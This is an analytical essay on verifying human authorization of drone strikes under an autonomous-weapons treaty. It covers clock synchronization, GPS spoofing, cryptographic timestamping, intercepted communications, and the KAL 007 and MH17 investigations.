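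Gubrud and Altmann mentioned in passing that a treaty might require "handshaking" between the operator and the system to confirm an attack. This could do more to make the film trustworthy than better detection software. Suppose the console displayed a random four-digit number and A had to key it in under the camera. Film from a quiet day would show the wrong digits, so the state would have to make new film after learning the number and before handing over the hash. That would be hard if the state had to hand over the hash within a minute, but not if it could wait for an inspector's visit. As with signed challenges, the number would have to come from a source that the state could not control.

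### The operator who goes along with it

In the backdating case, a commander tells A at 14:05 to approve an attack that the drone has already made on its own. Suppose every safeguard in this section is in place and A is willing. A's fingerprint unlocks the key. A's face matches the template, even if the treaty organization itself took the picture used to make it. The film shows A's own hands making a real press, and any movement of the controls matches A's habits. Only the time in the record is false, so an inspector has no mask, injected image or copied trace to find.

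Continuous authentication might catch a careless attempt to fabricate an authorization. If A was at lunch at 14:03, the log of face checks would have a gap that the state would have to fill with false data. There would be no gap if A had spent the whole shift at the console.

Biometric binding still makes the forgery somewhat riskier for the state. One officer with a copied key could approve an attack in A's name without A ever finding out. If approval required a fingerprint and a film that the state could not fake, A would have to take part and so would know what had happened. Gubrud and Altmann's proposed convention would make soldiers responsible for refusing to take part in violations and for reporting them.

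A would have reasons to stay quiet, though, because A may fear punishment and has now put their name to the approval. Sensors also read a frightened operator's finger the same way as a willing one's. Unless somebody talks, an inspector could expose the approval as fabricated only by showing that A pressed after 14:03:27.4, or that no command reached the drone before it fired.

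## Independent clocks and proof of when a command was made

If A approves the attack at 14:05 on a commander's order, every part of the record can be genuine except the time. Inspectors can expose that forgery only with timing evidence that did not come from the recording state alone. They would have to ask whether A gave the command before the drone fired, whether the record was made at the time written on it, and who could alter the clocks. Answering one of these questions may not help with the others.

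### Whether the command came before the shot

The console's clock recorded A's command at 14:03:25.1, and the drone's clock recorded the shot at 14:03:27.4. The 2.3-second gap shows the order of the two events only if the clocks agreed to within 2.3 seconds.

Most electronic clocks count the vibrations of a quartz crystal, and no two crystals vibrate at exactly the same rate. If each clock may run fast or slow by up to one part per million, it can gain or lose up to 0.0864 seconds in a day of 86,400 seconds. In the worst case, one gains while the other loses, and they diverge by about 0.17 seconds a day. If someone set both exactly right, they could differ by 2.3 seconds after about 13 days. From then on, A might have given the command after the shot, even if both clocks were working within that tolerance.

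Gubrud and Altmann did not specify how often inspectors would visit. If they came every 30 days and reset both clocks each time, the clocks could be 5.2 seconds apart just before the next visit. Inspectors could reduce this uncertainty by checking the clocks against their own reference before resetting them. If the console's clock had lost one second in 30 days, it had probably lost about half a second by day 15. That estimate assumes a steady rate, but a crystal's rate changes with temperature, and a drone goes through larger temperature swings than a control station.

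A better clock would remove most of the difficulty. Electronic Design's *Next-Gen Chip-Scale Atomic Clock* describes a small device that uses atoms to steady a crystal. Its initial error is at most 0.5 parts per billion, and its rate drifts by less than 0.9 parts per billion a month. Ignoring temperature, two of these clocks erring in opposite directions would take about two and a half years to diverge by 2.3 seconds. Hertz (2025), in *Microchip Designs Compact Low-Noise Atomic Clock Device for Defense*, reported that the device draws less than 295 milliwatts and that its maker intends it for uses including unmanned vehicles. It would suit a reusable drone but probably costs too much for a cheap one that destroys itself in the attack.

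Messages between the console and the drone can also show how far apart their clocks are. Suppose the console sends a message at 14:03:17.0 by its own clock. The drone receives it at 14:03:20.6 by its clock and answers a tenth of a second later, and the answer arrives when the console's clock reads 14:03:18.3. The messages spent 1.2 seconds traveling, or 0.6 seconds each way if both legs took equally long. The outgoing message would then have arrived at 14:03:17.6 console time, when the drone's clock read 14:03:20.6, so the console's clock is three seconds behind the drone's.

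If the legs took unequal times, the estimate could be wrong by up to 0.6 seconds. A's command, stamped 14:03:25.1, would then fall between 14:03:27.5 and 14:03:28.7 on the drone's clock, just after the shot in every case. This calculation would expose an honest clock fault or a forger who overlooked the message logs, but not a state that had rewritten the logs at both ends.

### Satellite time in a war zone

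Satellite navigation systems such as GPS supply time as well as position, so drones and control stations need not rely on their own crystals. *Requirements for Secure Clock Synchronization* (Narula and Humphreys, 2017) puts the accuracy at a few tens of nanoseconds, so a working receiver would make drift irrelevant to a 2.3-second gap. In war, however, armies jam satellite signals or replace them with false ones (spoofing).

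Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026), in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, looked for spoofing in the positions that ships broadcast. They flagged ships that appeared to be on land, to exceed 60 knots, or to be more than five kilometers from where they should have been based on their earlier movement. They then looked for places where many ships showed such errors at once. In data from more than 367,000 vessels between late November 2024 and early February 2025, they found 31 persistent hotspots, at least 22 of them with strong evidence of spoofing. One was in the Red Sea, at the spot where the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground months later. Another was in the Strait of Hormuz, more than a year before the 2026 Iran war.

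*SeaSpoofFinder* (2026) describes possible spoofing in the Baltic in January 2026, when ships sailing east past the Danish island of Bornholm suddenly reported positions toward Kaliningrad. Both studies measured false positions, not false times, but a receiver computes position and time from the same signals, so a false position is good reason to doubt the time.

GPS spoofing has already upset clocks on aircraft. In The Star's *GPS spoofers 'hack time' on commercial airlines, researchers say* (2024), Ken Munro, founder of the British security firm Pen Test Partners, described an airliner whose clocks jumped forward by years, which cut off its encrypted communications. The firm's *The unexpected effects of GPS spoofing on aviation safety* (2025) adds that many receivers will not move their clocks backward but will accept a jump forward. Blocking only backward changes partly protects engagement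 records. Setting the console's clock back would make a late command look early, but so would moving the drone's clock forward, because the shot would then appear to come later.

Spoofing could also make a truthful record look forged. If enemy signals pushed the console's clock forward by five seconds, A's genuine command would be stamped 14:03:30.1, after the shot. The state could truthfully blame spoofing, but a dishonest state could make the same claim. Measurements like Raymaker and colleagues' could help inspectors judge such claims by showing whether other receivers in the area were also affected.

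A spoofer can move a clock in one jump or gradually, as *Real-Time Rejection and Mitigation of Time Synchronization Attacks* (2018) explains. A crystal with a known maximum drift helps detect both. If the crystal can err by no more than one part per million, a larger disagreement with satellite time suggests a false signal. A spoofer who stayed below that limit would need more than two weeks to shift the clock by three seconds.

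### Why authenticated signals still need another clock

Europe's Galileo satellites now authenticate their navigation messages. A satellite sends a code computed with a secret key and discloses the key shortly afterwards. Anyone can forge a message once the key is public, so the receiver needs its own clock to make sure that the message arrived before the disclosure.

The clock does not need to be very accurate. *Crystal Oscillators in OSNMA-Enabled Receivers* (2025) examined the data sheets of cheap automotive oscillators and found that most would stay within the required 165 seconds if the clock always had power and a workshop reset it every two years. A check with that tolerance can catch an old message, but it would accept a signal that someone recorded and retransmitted three seconds late.

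Narula and Humphreys proved that every one-way time signal, even one that nobody can forge, is vulnerable to delay. A delayed signal carries the same valid code as a prompt one, and without further assumptions the receiver cannot distinguish the delay from an error in its own clock. The delay leaves the receiver's clock slow, so the console would record a late command with an earlier time. *Time Synchronization of TESLA-enabled GNSS Receivers* (2024) therefore requires each receiver to have an independent clock, set by two-way message exchange, with a known limit on drift between exchanges.

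Holdover means keeping time after losing the reference signal. *100-ns-level timing holdover after 12 years for rubidium atomic fountains* (2025) reports on laboratory clocks at the US Naval Observatory that can do this with an error of roughly 100 billionths of a second after 12 years. No drone could carry one, but a control station needs far less precision to time a button press to within a second.

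### Earliest and latest bounds

Even two perfect clocks cannot show that a file is as old as its time stamp, because whoever writes the file can put any time in it. The treaty organization would need evidence from outside the recording state of both the earliest and the latest time the file could have been written.

Suppose a public service publishes a new random number every minute, and the 14:03 record contains the number published at 14:03:00. If nobody could have known the number sooner, nobody could have finished the record before then, which sets the earliest possible time. Suppose also that an outside party receives the record's hash at 14:03:40. Because the state cannot find another record with the same hash, this record existed in its final form by then, which sets the latest possible time. Someone must therefore have finished the record within those 40 seconds.

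Each forgery below claims that A gave the command at 14:03:25.1.

| Forgery | When someone really made the command | Random number from 14:03:00 | Hash received by 14:03:40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdated | 14:05 | Available to the forger | Impossible to supply in time |
| Post-dated | 09:00 | Not yet published | Possible to supply |
| Replayed | 11:40 | Not yet published | Possible to supply |
| Inserted by software | 14:03:28 | Available to the forger | Possible to supply |

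The bound on the latest time a command could have been made detects the backdated command, while the bound on the earliest time detects the post-dated and replayed ones. Neither detects a command that a program inserts within the 40 seconds.

A late hash doesn't prove backdating, because a poor connection can also delay the hash of a genuine record. A treaty would have to set a deadline, and inspectors would have to treat a record as unproven if its hash arrived after it. The deadline may deter forgery even when inspectors can't prove it, much as backdating of executives' stock options fell after American companies had to report each grant within two business days.

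The random number must also be part of what A does, not just part of the file. If software added the 14:03:00 number to a file containing a press from 09:00, the bound would apply to the file, not the press. Similarly, Haber and Stornetta (1991) argued in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* that if any time can pass between creating a document and stamping it, the stamp is evidence only that nobody backdated it. They suggested making the stamp part of the act, for instance by having a telephone switch include data from the previous call before connecting the next.

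In a control station, the public number could replace both the one-use challenge that A's key signs and the digits that A types on camera. Everyone would see the same number, so inspectors would notice if the state reissued an old one.

### From linked certificates to public random numbers

Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta of Bellcore, a telephone research company, began with the laboratory notebook, whose sewn and numbered pages make it hard to slip in an entry later. Digital files lack this protection, and a timestamping service could collude with its customer, so they looked for a method that would not depend on the service's honesty.

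The service numbers each hash it receives and returns a signed certificate for it. The certificate also contains the previous customer's hash, the time of that request, and a hash of the previous certificate's links. The customer then learns who made the next request, and a challenger can ask that person for their certificate and check that the links agree.

Suppose the treaty organization ran such a service, and the hash of the 14:03 record received certificate 5,218. Norway holds 5,217 and Brazil holds 5,219. If the organization later put a different record in that place, the new record's hash would not match the one in Brazil's certificate. Even a corrupt organization could not easily favor one member, which should reassure states that distrust it. Haber and Stornetta identified one remaining fraud, a chain of false certificates long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger.

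The order of the certificates is stronger evidence than the times on them, because customers with neighboring certificates can confirm the order. *Some Timestamping Protocol Failures* describes a collusion attack on the scheme that works when only the stated time is checked. An inspector would therefore have to check both a certificate's stated time and its place in the chain.

Haber and Stornetta also proposed a scheme without a central service. The document's hash would determine which members of a large group had to sign it, so the customer could not choose friendly witnesses. But a forger could change a trivial detail of the record to get a new hash, and so a new set of witnesses, almost instantly. If half the members were dishonest and each record needed ten signatures, the forger would need only about 1,000 tries to get ten dishonest witnesses. Requiring 80 signatures would raise that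 to about 10^24 tries, but a control station under jamming could hardly collect that many.

Later versions combined many hashes into a tree by hashing them in pairs, then hashing the results the same way until a single code covered them all. With a million records, a customer needs only 20 other hashes to show that a record belongs to the tree. Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020) says the scheme assumes a durable and trusted place to publish the codes, and gives the weekend edition of the *New York Times* as an example. A message on the Cypherpunks mailing list (1994), apparently from one of the inventors, announced plans to close a tree more than once a minute.

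A timestamp can be needed after the hash function behind it is no longer secure. In 1991 Haber and Stornetta cited MD4 as a practical hash function that seemed reasonably secure, and researchers broke it within a few years. Haber and Stornetta proposed stamping the old certificate again with a newer method before the old method fails. A treaty organization would need to do this too, since a war crimes court might ask for an engagement record decades later.

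The Time-Stamp Protocol, an internet standard from 2001, is simpler than the 1991 design in that it does not require links between certificates. A customer sends a hash to a time-stamping authority, which returns it with the time, a serial number and a signature. Without links, the customer has to trust the authority. European Union law presumes that a stamp from an approved provider shows the correct time. Courts may find such a stamp sufficient for contracts, but states accusing each other of illegal attacks would probably want links as well.

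NIST already runs a public beacon that publishes 512 random bits every minute and links each value to earlier ones. A treaty could not rely on that beacon alone, because other parties might suspect that American forces could learn the numbers early and have operators sign them in advance. The League of Entropy, a group of universities and companies, jointly produces random values every few seconds, so no single member can learn the next value early. A console could also combine values from several rival sources in one hash, and a state would then have to know all of them in advance to prepare a command.

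### What a forger can do in a few seconds

Suppose the console hashed everything it recorded in each minute and sent the hash to the treaty organization when the minute ended. After a shot at 14:03:27.4, the state would have 32.6 seconds to alter the record before the 14:04:00 hash. With a hash every ten seconds, it would have 2.6 seconds.

Regular hashes would also hide the attacks from the organization, because a minute with an engagement produces the same kind of hash as a minute without one. One hash a minute comes to about 46 kilobytes a day. If 1,000 stations did this at staggered times, a new hash would arrive every 0.06 seconds on average, so the hashes before and after each one in the chain would closely fix its time.

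A person could hardly decide to cover up an attack, press the button and produce a consistent film in 2.6 seconds, but software with access to A's key could add a command in a fraction of a second. Shortening the interval further would not solve this, because the state could have written the software months earlier.

Haber and Stornetta called a document "tamper-unpredictable" if nobody has the motive or the knowledge to alter it until long after its creation. An early timestamp makes such a document credible. Prompt stamps would therefore work well against improvised cover-ups. If a drone fired because of a fault, or a squadron switched modes without permission, the state might not know that it had anything to hide until after the hash had been sent out. Prompt stamps would work poorly if the state had decided before the war to use autonomous attacks and disguise them, because it could falsify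 the records before they were stamped.

The bounds also don't show whether the command came before the shot when both fall in one interval. If A pressed at 14:03:29 and the console recorded 14:03:25.1, the hash sent at 14:03:30 would still match the record. An outside party could prove the order only if it received the command's hash before the shot at 14:03:27.4. Sending the hash within those 2.3 seconds is technically possible, but it would be a form of live monitoring, which Altmann rejects.

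Inspectors could establish that A's command came before the launch, without outside help or even synchronized clocks, if the drone's glass box stored a receipt for the command before the missile left. They would have to trust that the box had recorded the two events in the right sequence.

### When the hash cannot leave

Armed forces cannot guarantee a connection every ten seconds. Gaur reports in *Battle To Control GPS And Radio Signals Raises Civilian Safety Concerns* that the Middle East crisis of early 2026 brought the highest concentration of maritime jamming on record. Gaur also reports that militaries are responding with drones that can navigate and select targets without radio links. Jamming therefore encourages autonomous attacks and can also delay the evidence about them.

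During an outage, the console could keep linking each minute's hash to the one before and send the latest hash when the connection returned. That one hash would commit the state to everything recorded since the connection failed. If the outage lasted from 13:50 to 16:10, the state could have rewritten the 14:03 record at any time before 16:10, but not afterwards. If the console stored its hashes for an inspector instead of transmitting them, as in Gubrud and Altmann's original scheme, the state might have weeks to rewrite the record.

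A dishonest state could claim jamming whenever it needed more time. Inspectors could compare the claim with interference reported by nearby ships and aircraft, but they could not easily tell whether the state had unplugged a cable itself. A treaty might reasonably accept occasional gaps and treat late hashes as suspicious only if they coincided with attacks unusually often.

Earliest bounds should survive combat better than latest bounds, because the console only has to receive the random number. Receiving a broadcast does not reveal the console's position, whereas sending a hash might. The keys that Galileo satellites disclose could serve as the random numbers, since nobody outside the system can predict them. A spoofer could retransmit a genuine key late but could not deliver it early, so the delay that defeats satellite clocks would not break this bound. If the console missed some numbers,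 the bound would become looser. For example, if its latest number dated from 13:00, the bound would not exclude a command that A had signed at 13:05 for later use.

### An inspector's clock in the state's building

Suppose the treaty organization puts its own clock in a sealed box at the control station. Between visits, the box stays in the state's building and runs on the state's power supply, and the state's equipment delivers the signals that the box stamps. Even a correct clock records only when a signal arrives. If the state's equipment held back the signal of a shot for three seconds, the time stamp would be three seconds later than the shot.

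This is a reason to prefer a glass box on the weapon that detects the launch with its own sensor over one that relies on the weapon to report it. For the same reason, the box must time the movement of the button's switch itself, without software in between.

The organization can check the clock remotely. It sends the box a random number, and the box signs that number together with its current clock reading. If the organization sent the number at 12:00:00.0 and received the answer at 12:00:00.8, the box must have read its clock between those two moments. Comparing the reading with the midpoint gives the clock's error to within 0.4 seconds. The state can delay the messages, but this only lengthens the exchange, and the organization could reject any exchange longer than a second. With a daily check, even an ordinary crystal clock would stay within about half a second of a known time.

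Narula and Humphreys set out the conditions under which such an exchange is secure against an attacker on the connection:

- Both sides must send signals that the attacker cannot predict.
- No path between them can be appreciably faster than the one they use.
- The side checking the time must know how long an honest round trip takes and be able to measure it precisely.

If these conditions were strictly met, an attacker could shift the clock unnoticed only by forging a signature or sending a signal faster than light. A treaty organization that could tolerate an error of half a second would not need to meet them strictly.

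Narula and Humphreys assumed, however, that the attacker controlled only the connection and that the stations at both ends were honest. At a control station, the state under suspicion has the box as well. If it extracted the box's secret key, it could sign whatever time it chose, and the organization's daily checks would show no problem. Even if the key stayed safe, the box would give the correct time for a press whether a person or a machine had made it.

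## Checking records against intercepted communications

A clock in the control station can time only what happens there, but a command Operator A gave at 14:03:25.1 would also have had to travel to the drone. Most drones receive their commands by radio, and anyone within range with a suitable receiver can record the signal. If an enemy unit was recording the drone's radio link and picked up nothing at 14:03:25, the record of a command looks doubtful.

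In principle, this check works against inserted, replayed, backdated and post-dated commands, because in each case the drone fired without having received an order. It fails if software at the console transmits an order in A's name, since a listener can't tell whether a person or software sent it.

In *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, Kallenborn (2025) argues that inspectors should look for evidence after an attack. One source he suggests is signals intelligence about orders or about plans to use autonomous weapons, which would mostly be conversations. This could expose forgeries that are hard to detect otherwise. If someone recorded the commander telling A at 14:05 to approve the 14:03 attack, the recording would show that the command was backdated, even though the key, the fingerprint and the film were all genuine.

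### What a listener can learn without the key

Military links are usually encrypted, so an outsider can't read them, but can still measure when a signal was sent, on what frequency, for how long and roughly how much data it carried. Two receivers in different places can each take a bearing on the signal, and the transmitter is where the two bearings cross.

A drone sending video to its operator transmits millions of bits a second, while the operator's commands need very little data, so traffic looks different in each direction. *PiNcH*, the drone detector mentioned earlier, used the size and spacing of encrypted packets to tell whether a small commercial drone was present and how it was moving.

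If a listener's log shows that all traffic to and from the drone stopped at 14:02 and resumed at 14:06, it would contradict a record in which A watched the target on live video and ordered the attack at 14:03:25. A short burst toward the drone at 14:03:25 would fit the record, but the burst could have been a steering correction.

A complete break in traffic is the most useful thing a listener can find. A control station in contact with a drone may send it small messages several times a second, and any of them could be an engagement command. Some links also send data at a constant rate, filling the gaps with meaningless bits, so that an enemy can't tell an attack from routine flight. A state could adopt such a link for honest reasons, and the listener would then learn only whether the link was working.

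### Links that an outsider may not hear

A listener can also miss a genuine command. A 200-byte message on a link that carries a million bits a second lasts 1.6 milliseconds. A receiver that scans many frequencies in turn could easily be tuned elsewhere at that moment, and many military radios change frequency constantly to make this more likely. A receiver outside the narrow beam of a directional antenna may pick up almost nothing, and hills also block signals.

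Satellite relay moves the traffic out of reach of most ground receivers. The control station may be thousands of kilometers from the front, and its dish points at the sky. A listener near the drone might pick up the satellite's downward beam, which covers a wide area, but would have to separate the drone's traffic from that of other users. The relay also adds a delay of about 0.24 seconds, the time a signal takes to travel up to a satellite in geostationary orbit, 36,000 kilometers above the equator, and down again. A command sent at 14:03:25.1 would reach the drone at about 14:03:25.3.

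Many drones in Ukraine receive commands through a thin optical fiber, often 10 kilometers long or more, that they unreel as they fly. Both armies adopted these drones because radio jamming can't stop them. The drones send no radio signals to their operators, so a radio receiver picks up nothing whether or not the operator gave a command. If a state said a recording was silent because the drone used fiber, investigators could look for the fiber on the ground. Finding it would support the explanation but would not show that a command had passed along it.

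### How far silence should raise suspicion

How strongly a silent recording suggests forgery depends on how often the listener would have missed a real command. Suppose inspectors start with a 20% suspicion that the authorization for the 14:03 attack is forged. Suppose also that when a command is forged, the listener records silence at the claimed time in 95% of cases and an unrelated signal in the other 5%.

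In a hypothetical set of 1,000 such cases, 200 are forged and 800 are genuine. The listener hears nothing in 190 of the forged cases. If the listener misses 30% of genuine commands, 240 of the genuine cases are also silent. Of the 430 silent cases, 190 are forged, or about 44%. This share changes greatly with the miss rate.

| Share of genuine commands missed | Silent cases that are genuine | Silent cases that are forged | Suspicion after silence |
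|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 | 190 | 83% |
| 30% | 240 | 190 | 44% |
| 60% | 480 | 190 | 28% |
| 100% (optical fiber) | 800 | 190 | 19% |

If an authorization was supposedly sent over an ordinary radio link and a good receiver picked up no signal, that silence is almost enough to support a serious accusation of forgery. If the receiver was mediocre, the authorization is still more likely to be genuine than forged. If the link was fiber, silence slightly lowers the suspicion of forgery, because forgeries are sometimes accompanied by unrelated signals that a receiver could pick up.

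These rates are hypothetical, and an inspector would have to measure the real ones. The listener could report what share of commands it recorded in test flights with the same type of drone, or in engagements that nobody disputes. An accuser would be tempted to quote the rate from its best day, but interference on the day of the attack, distance to the drone and terrain could each raise the miss rate from 5% to 30%.

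With a 30% miss rate, the listener records a signal in 560 genuine cases and ten forged ones, so hearing a signal lowers the suspicion of forgery from 20% to just under 2%. This assumes that the state is not trying to deceive the listener. If it sent a meaningless burst during every autonomous attack, the listener would miss the false bursts as often as the real signals, and the suspicion would stay at 20% whatever the listener heard. A false burst is easy to send, but it has to be sent during the attack, so a state that decides to forge the record only afterwards can't use one.

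### The fighter pilot's words over Sakhalin

The two best-known cases in which governments used intercepts to establish who fired a weapon both involve airliners and intercepted voice communications, not encrypted drone links. Early on 1 September 1983, local time, a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, a Boeing 747 that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. The Soviet news agency TASS first reported that an unidentified plane had ignored warnings and flown on toward the Sea of Japan.

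Japanese ground stations had recorded the Soviet pilots talking to their controllers. Reagan (1983) quoted extracts in a televised address, *Korean Airline Massacre*. At 18:26:20 Greenwich time, one pilot reported, "I have executed the launch." Two seconds later he added, "The target is destroyed." The United States played the tape to the UN Security Council on 6 September, and the Soviet government admitted the same day that its forces had shot the airliner down.

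The tape had only half of the conversation because the Japanese stations had not recorded the controllers. American officials still drew conclusions from what they did not hear. On 2 September Secretary of State George Shultz said there was no indication that the Soviets had tried to warn the plane by firing tracers. On 6 September Lawrence Eagleburger, the acting secretary, said the recording revealed no warnings.

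On 11 September the State Department corrected the transcript. Its linguists had enhanced the poor-quality tape electronically and replayed it hundreds of times. They now read a passage at 18:20:49 that they had not understood before as "I am firing cannon bursts", and they changed "I have enough time" to "They do not see me". The inference from silence had failed because the words were on the tape but nobody had made them out. A weak burst in a noisy recording of a drone's link could be missed in the same way.

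The department argued that the correction changed nothing important, since the airliner's crew had made a routine call to Tokyo more than two minutes after the cannon fire and hadn't mentioned the shots. Later evidence supported this part of its case. The Soviet Union had found the cockpit voice recorder in October 1983 and concealed it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviet Story on KAL Shootdown Unravels With Transcripts' Release*. The recording gave no sign that the crew knew about the fighters. The Soviet pilot told the newspaper *Izvestia* that he had fired armor-piercing rounds because he had no tracers. Without tracers, the shots would have been very hard to see.

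The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, reopened its inquiry after Russia agreed to hand over the recorders and the Soviet command's own tapes. ICAO's *Report of the Completion of the Fact-Finding Investigation Regarding the Shooting Down* (1993) found that the Soviet tapes matched the pilots' transmissions as Japanese and American listeners had recorded them in 1983. An accuser's intercepts are rarely tested this well, and this test came ten years later, only after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

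The Soviet tapes also contained the orders to the pilot, which the Japanese recording had left out. At 18:19 the controllers told him to flash his lights and force the plane to land, and at 18:20 they told him to fire a warning burst. At 18:22 the command again ordered him to destroy the target. A treaty on autonomous weapons would require such orders.

Two details would matter in the 14:03 dispute. First, the pilot's report was genuine but wrong. The airliner flew on for at least 12 minutes after he called it destroyed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Death of Korean Air Lines Flight 007*. Second, the recorded times conflict. In Reagan's extracts the pilot reports the launch at 18:26:20, but in the inquiry's *Summary of Findings and Conclusions* a missile hit the plane at 18:26:02. The clocks probably disagreed, since a pilot would hardly wait so long to report a launch.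 An 18-second error did not matter for establishing who shot down the airliner, but it would make an intercept useless for deciding whether A's command came 2.3 seconds before a shot.

### Phone calls about a missile launcher

On 17 July 2014 a Buk, a mobile anti-aircraft missile system, shot down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, where Russian-backed separatists were fighting the Ukrainian army. All 298 people on board were killed. Much of the evidence about who had brought the Buk came from intercepted phone calls between separatists, which Ukraine supplied to the Dutch-led investigation. Ukraine had an interest in blaming its enemy. Similarly, a force under drone attack would usually be the best placed to intercept the attacker's communications, but also the least neutral source.

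When investigators released more of the intercepted calls in November 2019, the Russian foreign ministry's spokeswoman said nobody had confirmed that they were authentic (The Moscow Times, *Russia Questions Authenticity of Dutch MH17 Phone Intercepts*, 2019). Some of the accused also suggested, outside the courtroom, that the audio and images had been tampered with. The Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *Status of the investigation and position on the progress of the trial* (2020) describes the prosecutors' efforts to validate the calls and raises the question of further examination by experts.

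The District Court of The Hague gave its conclusions on the intercepted calls in November 2022, in its *Transcript of the MH17 judgment hearing* (2022). Experts had found no sign that the calls were unreliable or edited, and investigators had convincingly identified the speakers. The judges also compared the calls with other evidence. On the morning of 17 July, separatists discussed a Buk on its way to "Pervomaiske". Phone mast data showed that the phones of the people escorting it moved along the route they described. Photographs and videos showed a Buk on the same white-cabbed truck at several points along that route, and smoke-trail photographs and a witness placed the launch in a field near Pervomaiskyi.

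The judges found it "inconceivable" that anyone could have fabricated so much evidence of such different kinds, so quickly and without a trace. But they said the material that Russian authorities had presented to blame Ukraine had repeatedly turned out to be forged or showed clear signs of tampering.

This reasoning applies only partly to a drone attack. The MH17 launcher spent hours on public roads, where residents filmed it and its escorts talked on ordinary phones. An engagement command takes a fraction of a second and leaves nothing for a passer-by to photograph, so investigators would have little other evidence to compare with a single recording of silence at 14:03.

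One of the accused, Oleg Pulatov, said instead that the separatists had staged the calls to make Ukrainian eavesdroppers believe they had a working Buk. The court called this totally implausible, because there was a real launcher and it had fired. But anyone who knows that an enemy is listening can transmit something false, and the false bursts described above would mislead eavesdroppers about an autonomous attack in the same way.

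The calls also did not include the decision to fire. The judges could not establish what the Buk's crew had done, who had ordered the launch or why. They thought the crew had probably mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft.

Igor Girkin, the separatists' military commander, had not mentioned a Buk by phone before the launch. The judges did not take this silence as proof that he was unaware of the weapon. They considered it "extremely plausible", given his position, that he knew of it, but found that the evidence did not prove it. They convicted him because he had the authority to decide whether such a weapon was used and had accepted its use. The court convicted Girkin and two other men in their absence and acquitted Pulatov.

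In May 2025 the ICAO Council found that Russia had failed to meet its obligations under the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, which prohibits the use of weapons against civil aircraft in flight. In July the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for the shooting down. The court did not need to decide exactly who had fired the missile, because it held Russia answerable for the separatists' actions as well as those of its own forces. Russia rejected both rulings and appealed against the ICAO decision to the International Court of Justice.

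Under a treaty that required a human decision, inspectors would have to determine whether somebody had ordered the 14:03 attack. Its legality would depend on that, even if everyone agreed on which state owned the drone.

### Forged and selective accusations

An accuser can also falsify evidence by intercepting a genuine command, deleting the signal from the recording, and presenting the silence as proof of an autonomous attack. This is much easier than forging a voice, because a silent recording has no accent, vocabulary or background noise for experts to examine. The accuser could also produce the silence by switching the receiver off.

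A recording meant to prove silence should therefore contain other signals that show the receiver was working. The 1993 inquiry into flight 007 examined a tape from Tokyo air traffic control on which every channel, including the time signal, went silent for 4 minutes and 1 second. Japanese officials explained that an operator had probably stopped the recorder and rewound it to check an unclear message. Without the time channel, the gap could have been mistaken for a quiet period on the radio. In the drone case, inspectors would want the recording of 14:03 to include the drone's own video signal or signals from known stations nearby.

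An accuser can mislead more safely by selecting genuine intercepts than by forging them. In August 1964 the United States bombed North Vietnam after reports of a second attack on U.S. destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin. Robert Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency, later concluded that the attack had not happened, and that the agency had forwarded the few intercepts that seemed to confirm it while withholding most of the rest.

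In 1983 the United States based its case against the Soviet Union on a genuine tape but claimed more than the tape could support. Reagan said there was no way the pilot could have mistaken the plane for anything but a civilian airliner. US intelligence officials had quickly concluded that the Soviets had not realized the plane was civilian, according to documents described in the Los Angeles Times article *Soviets May Have Erred on KAL Jet*. The 1993 summary says that the Soviet command assumed it was shooting down an RC-135, an American reconnaissance plane. Alvin Snyder, who made the video that the United States showed at the UN, later said that the government had deliberately distorted the information behind it, according to *US hid evidence on shooting down of Korean airliner* in the left-wing newspaper Green Left. Since the Soviet tapes later matched the intercepts, the government probably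 distorted the information by selecting material rather than by inventing words.

An accuser who recorded no signal could wrongly conclude that no person gave the order. Inspectors could guard against this by asking for every recording from every receiver in the area for an hour or so around the attack. The MH17 trial is a partial model, because the defense had access to many documents outside the prosecution's file and could ask for more of them to be added. The judges also criticized the prosecutors for publishing evidence online in May 2022 without the defense's objections to it, but found that this had not made the trial unfair.

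### Why listeners keep their recordings secret

Governments often refuse to release intercepts because the recordings reveal how they listen. A recording of the drone's link would show the drone's owner which frequencies the intercepting government can find, how weak a signal it can pick up and perhaps where its receivers are. The owner could then change the link, and the government would lose a source of warning about future attacks. It may decide that accusing a state of one illegal attack isn't worth losing that warning.

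States can remain reluctant to release intelligence for years. In a progress paper on the inquiry into flight 007, ICAO (1993) noted that Russia had supplied original tapes of its controllers, but Japan had provided only transcripts of the pilots' intercepted communications, "as recorded by a Japanese source". The MH17 investigators faced a similar limit. American officials said soon after the crash that the United States had observed the launch, but it never published the satellite images behind the claim.

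A small panel of experts could examine an intercept in private, but the accused state would then have to answer evidence it could not test. RUSADA made this complaint about the two files that WADA withheld in the Moscow laboratory case. The Dutch court let defense lawyers question M58, a protected witness who said he had seen the Buk launch. They questioned him for several days before an investigating judge, with some restrictions to keep him safe. Experts acting for the accused state could similarly question the receiver's operators about its settings and failures without learning its location.

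### Several listeners and recordings lodged early

More than one listener would help with both missed signals and forgery. If two independent receivers each miss 30% of genuine commands, both will miss the same one only 9% of the time. With the earlier figures, and still assuming that forged commands coincide with silence 95% of the time, both receivers would pick up nothing in 72 genuine cases and 190 forged ones. Silence at both would therefore raise the probability of forgery to about 73%. A third receiver would raise it to about 90%.

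Additional receivers help only if they are unlikely to fail for the same reason, however. A second receiver adds nothing if the same hill blocks both, and no number of receivers can pick up traffic on a fiber link. Allied states may also share equipment, software and a wish to blame the same enemy. The best second listener would be a neutral neighbor or a country that usually sides with the accused. Such a country would have little reason to come forward, so a treaty might have to promise that only inspectors would learn which states had contributed intercepts.

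Both sides should also send the treaty organization a hash of their evidence before either sees the other's. Otherwise, if the state learned that the enemy had recorded a burst at 14:03:24.8, it could write a command into its record at that moment. If the enemy learned that the record put the command at 14:03:25.1, it could cut that second out of its recording. Each hash would show the latest date the evidence could have been created, as the control station's own hash does for its record.

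An accuser could still alter its recording before lodging the hash. But it would not yet know which second the record would give for the order, so it would have to remove every transmission that could have carried one. That would leave a much longer gap, which another listener's recording might contradict.

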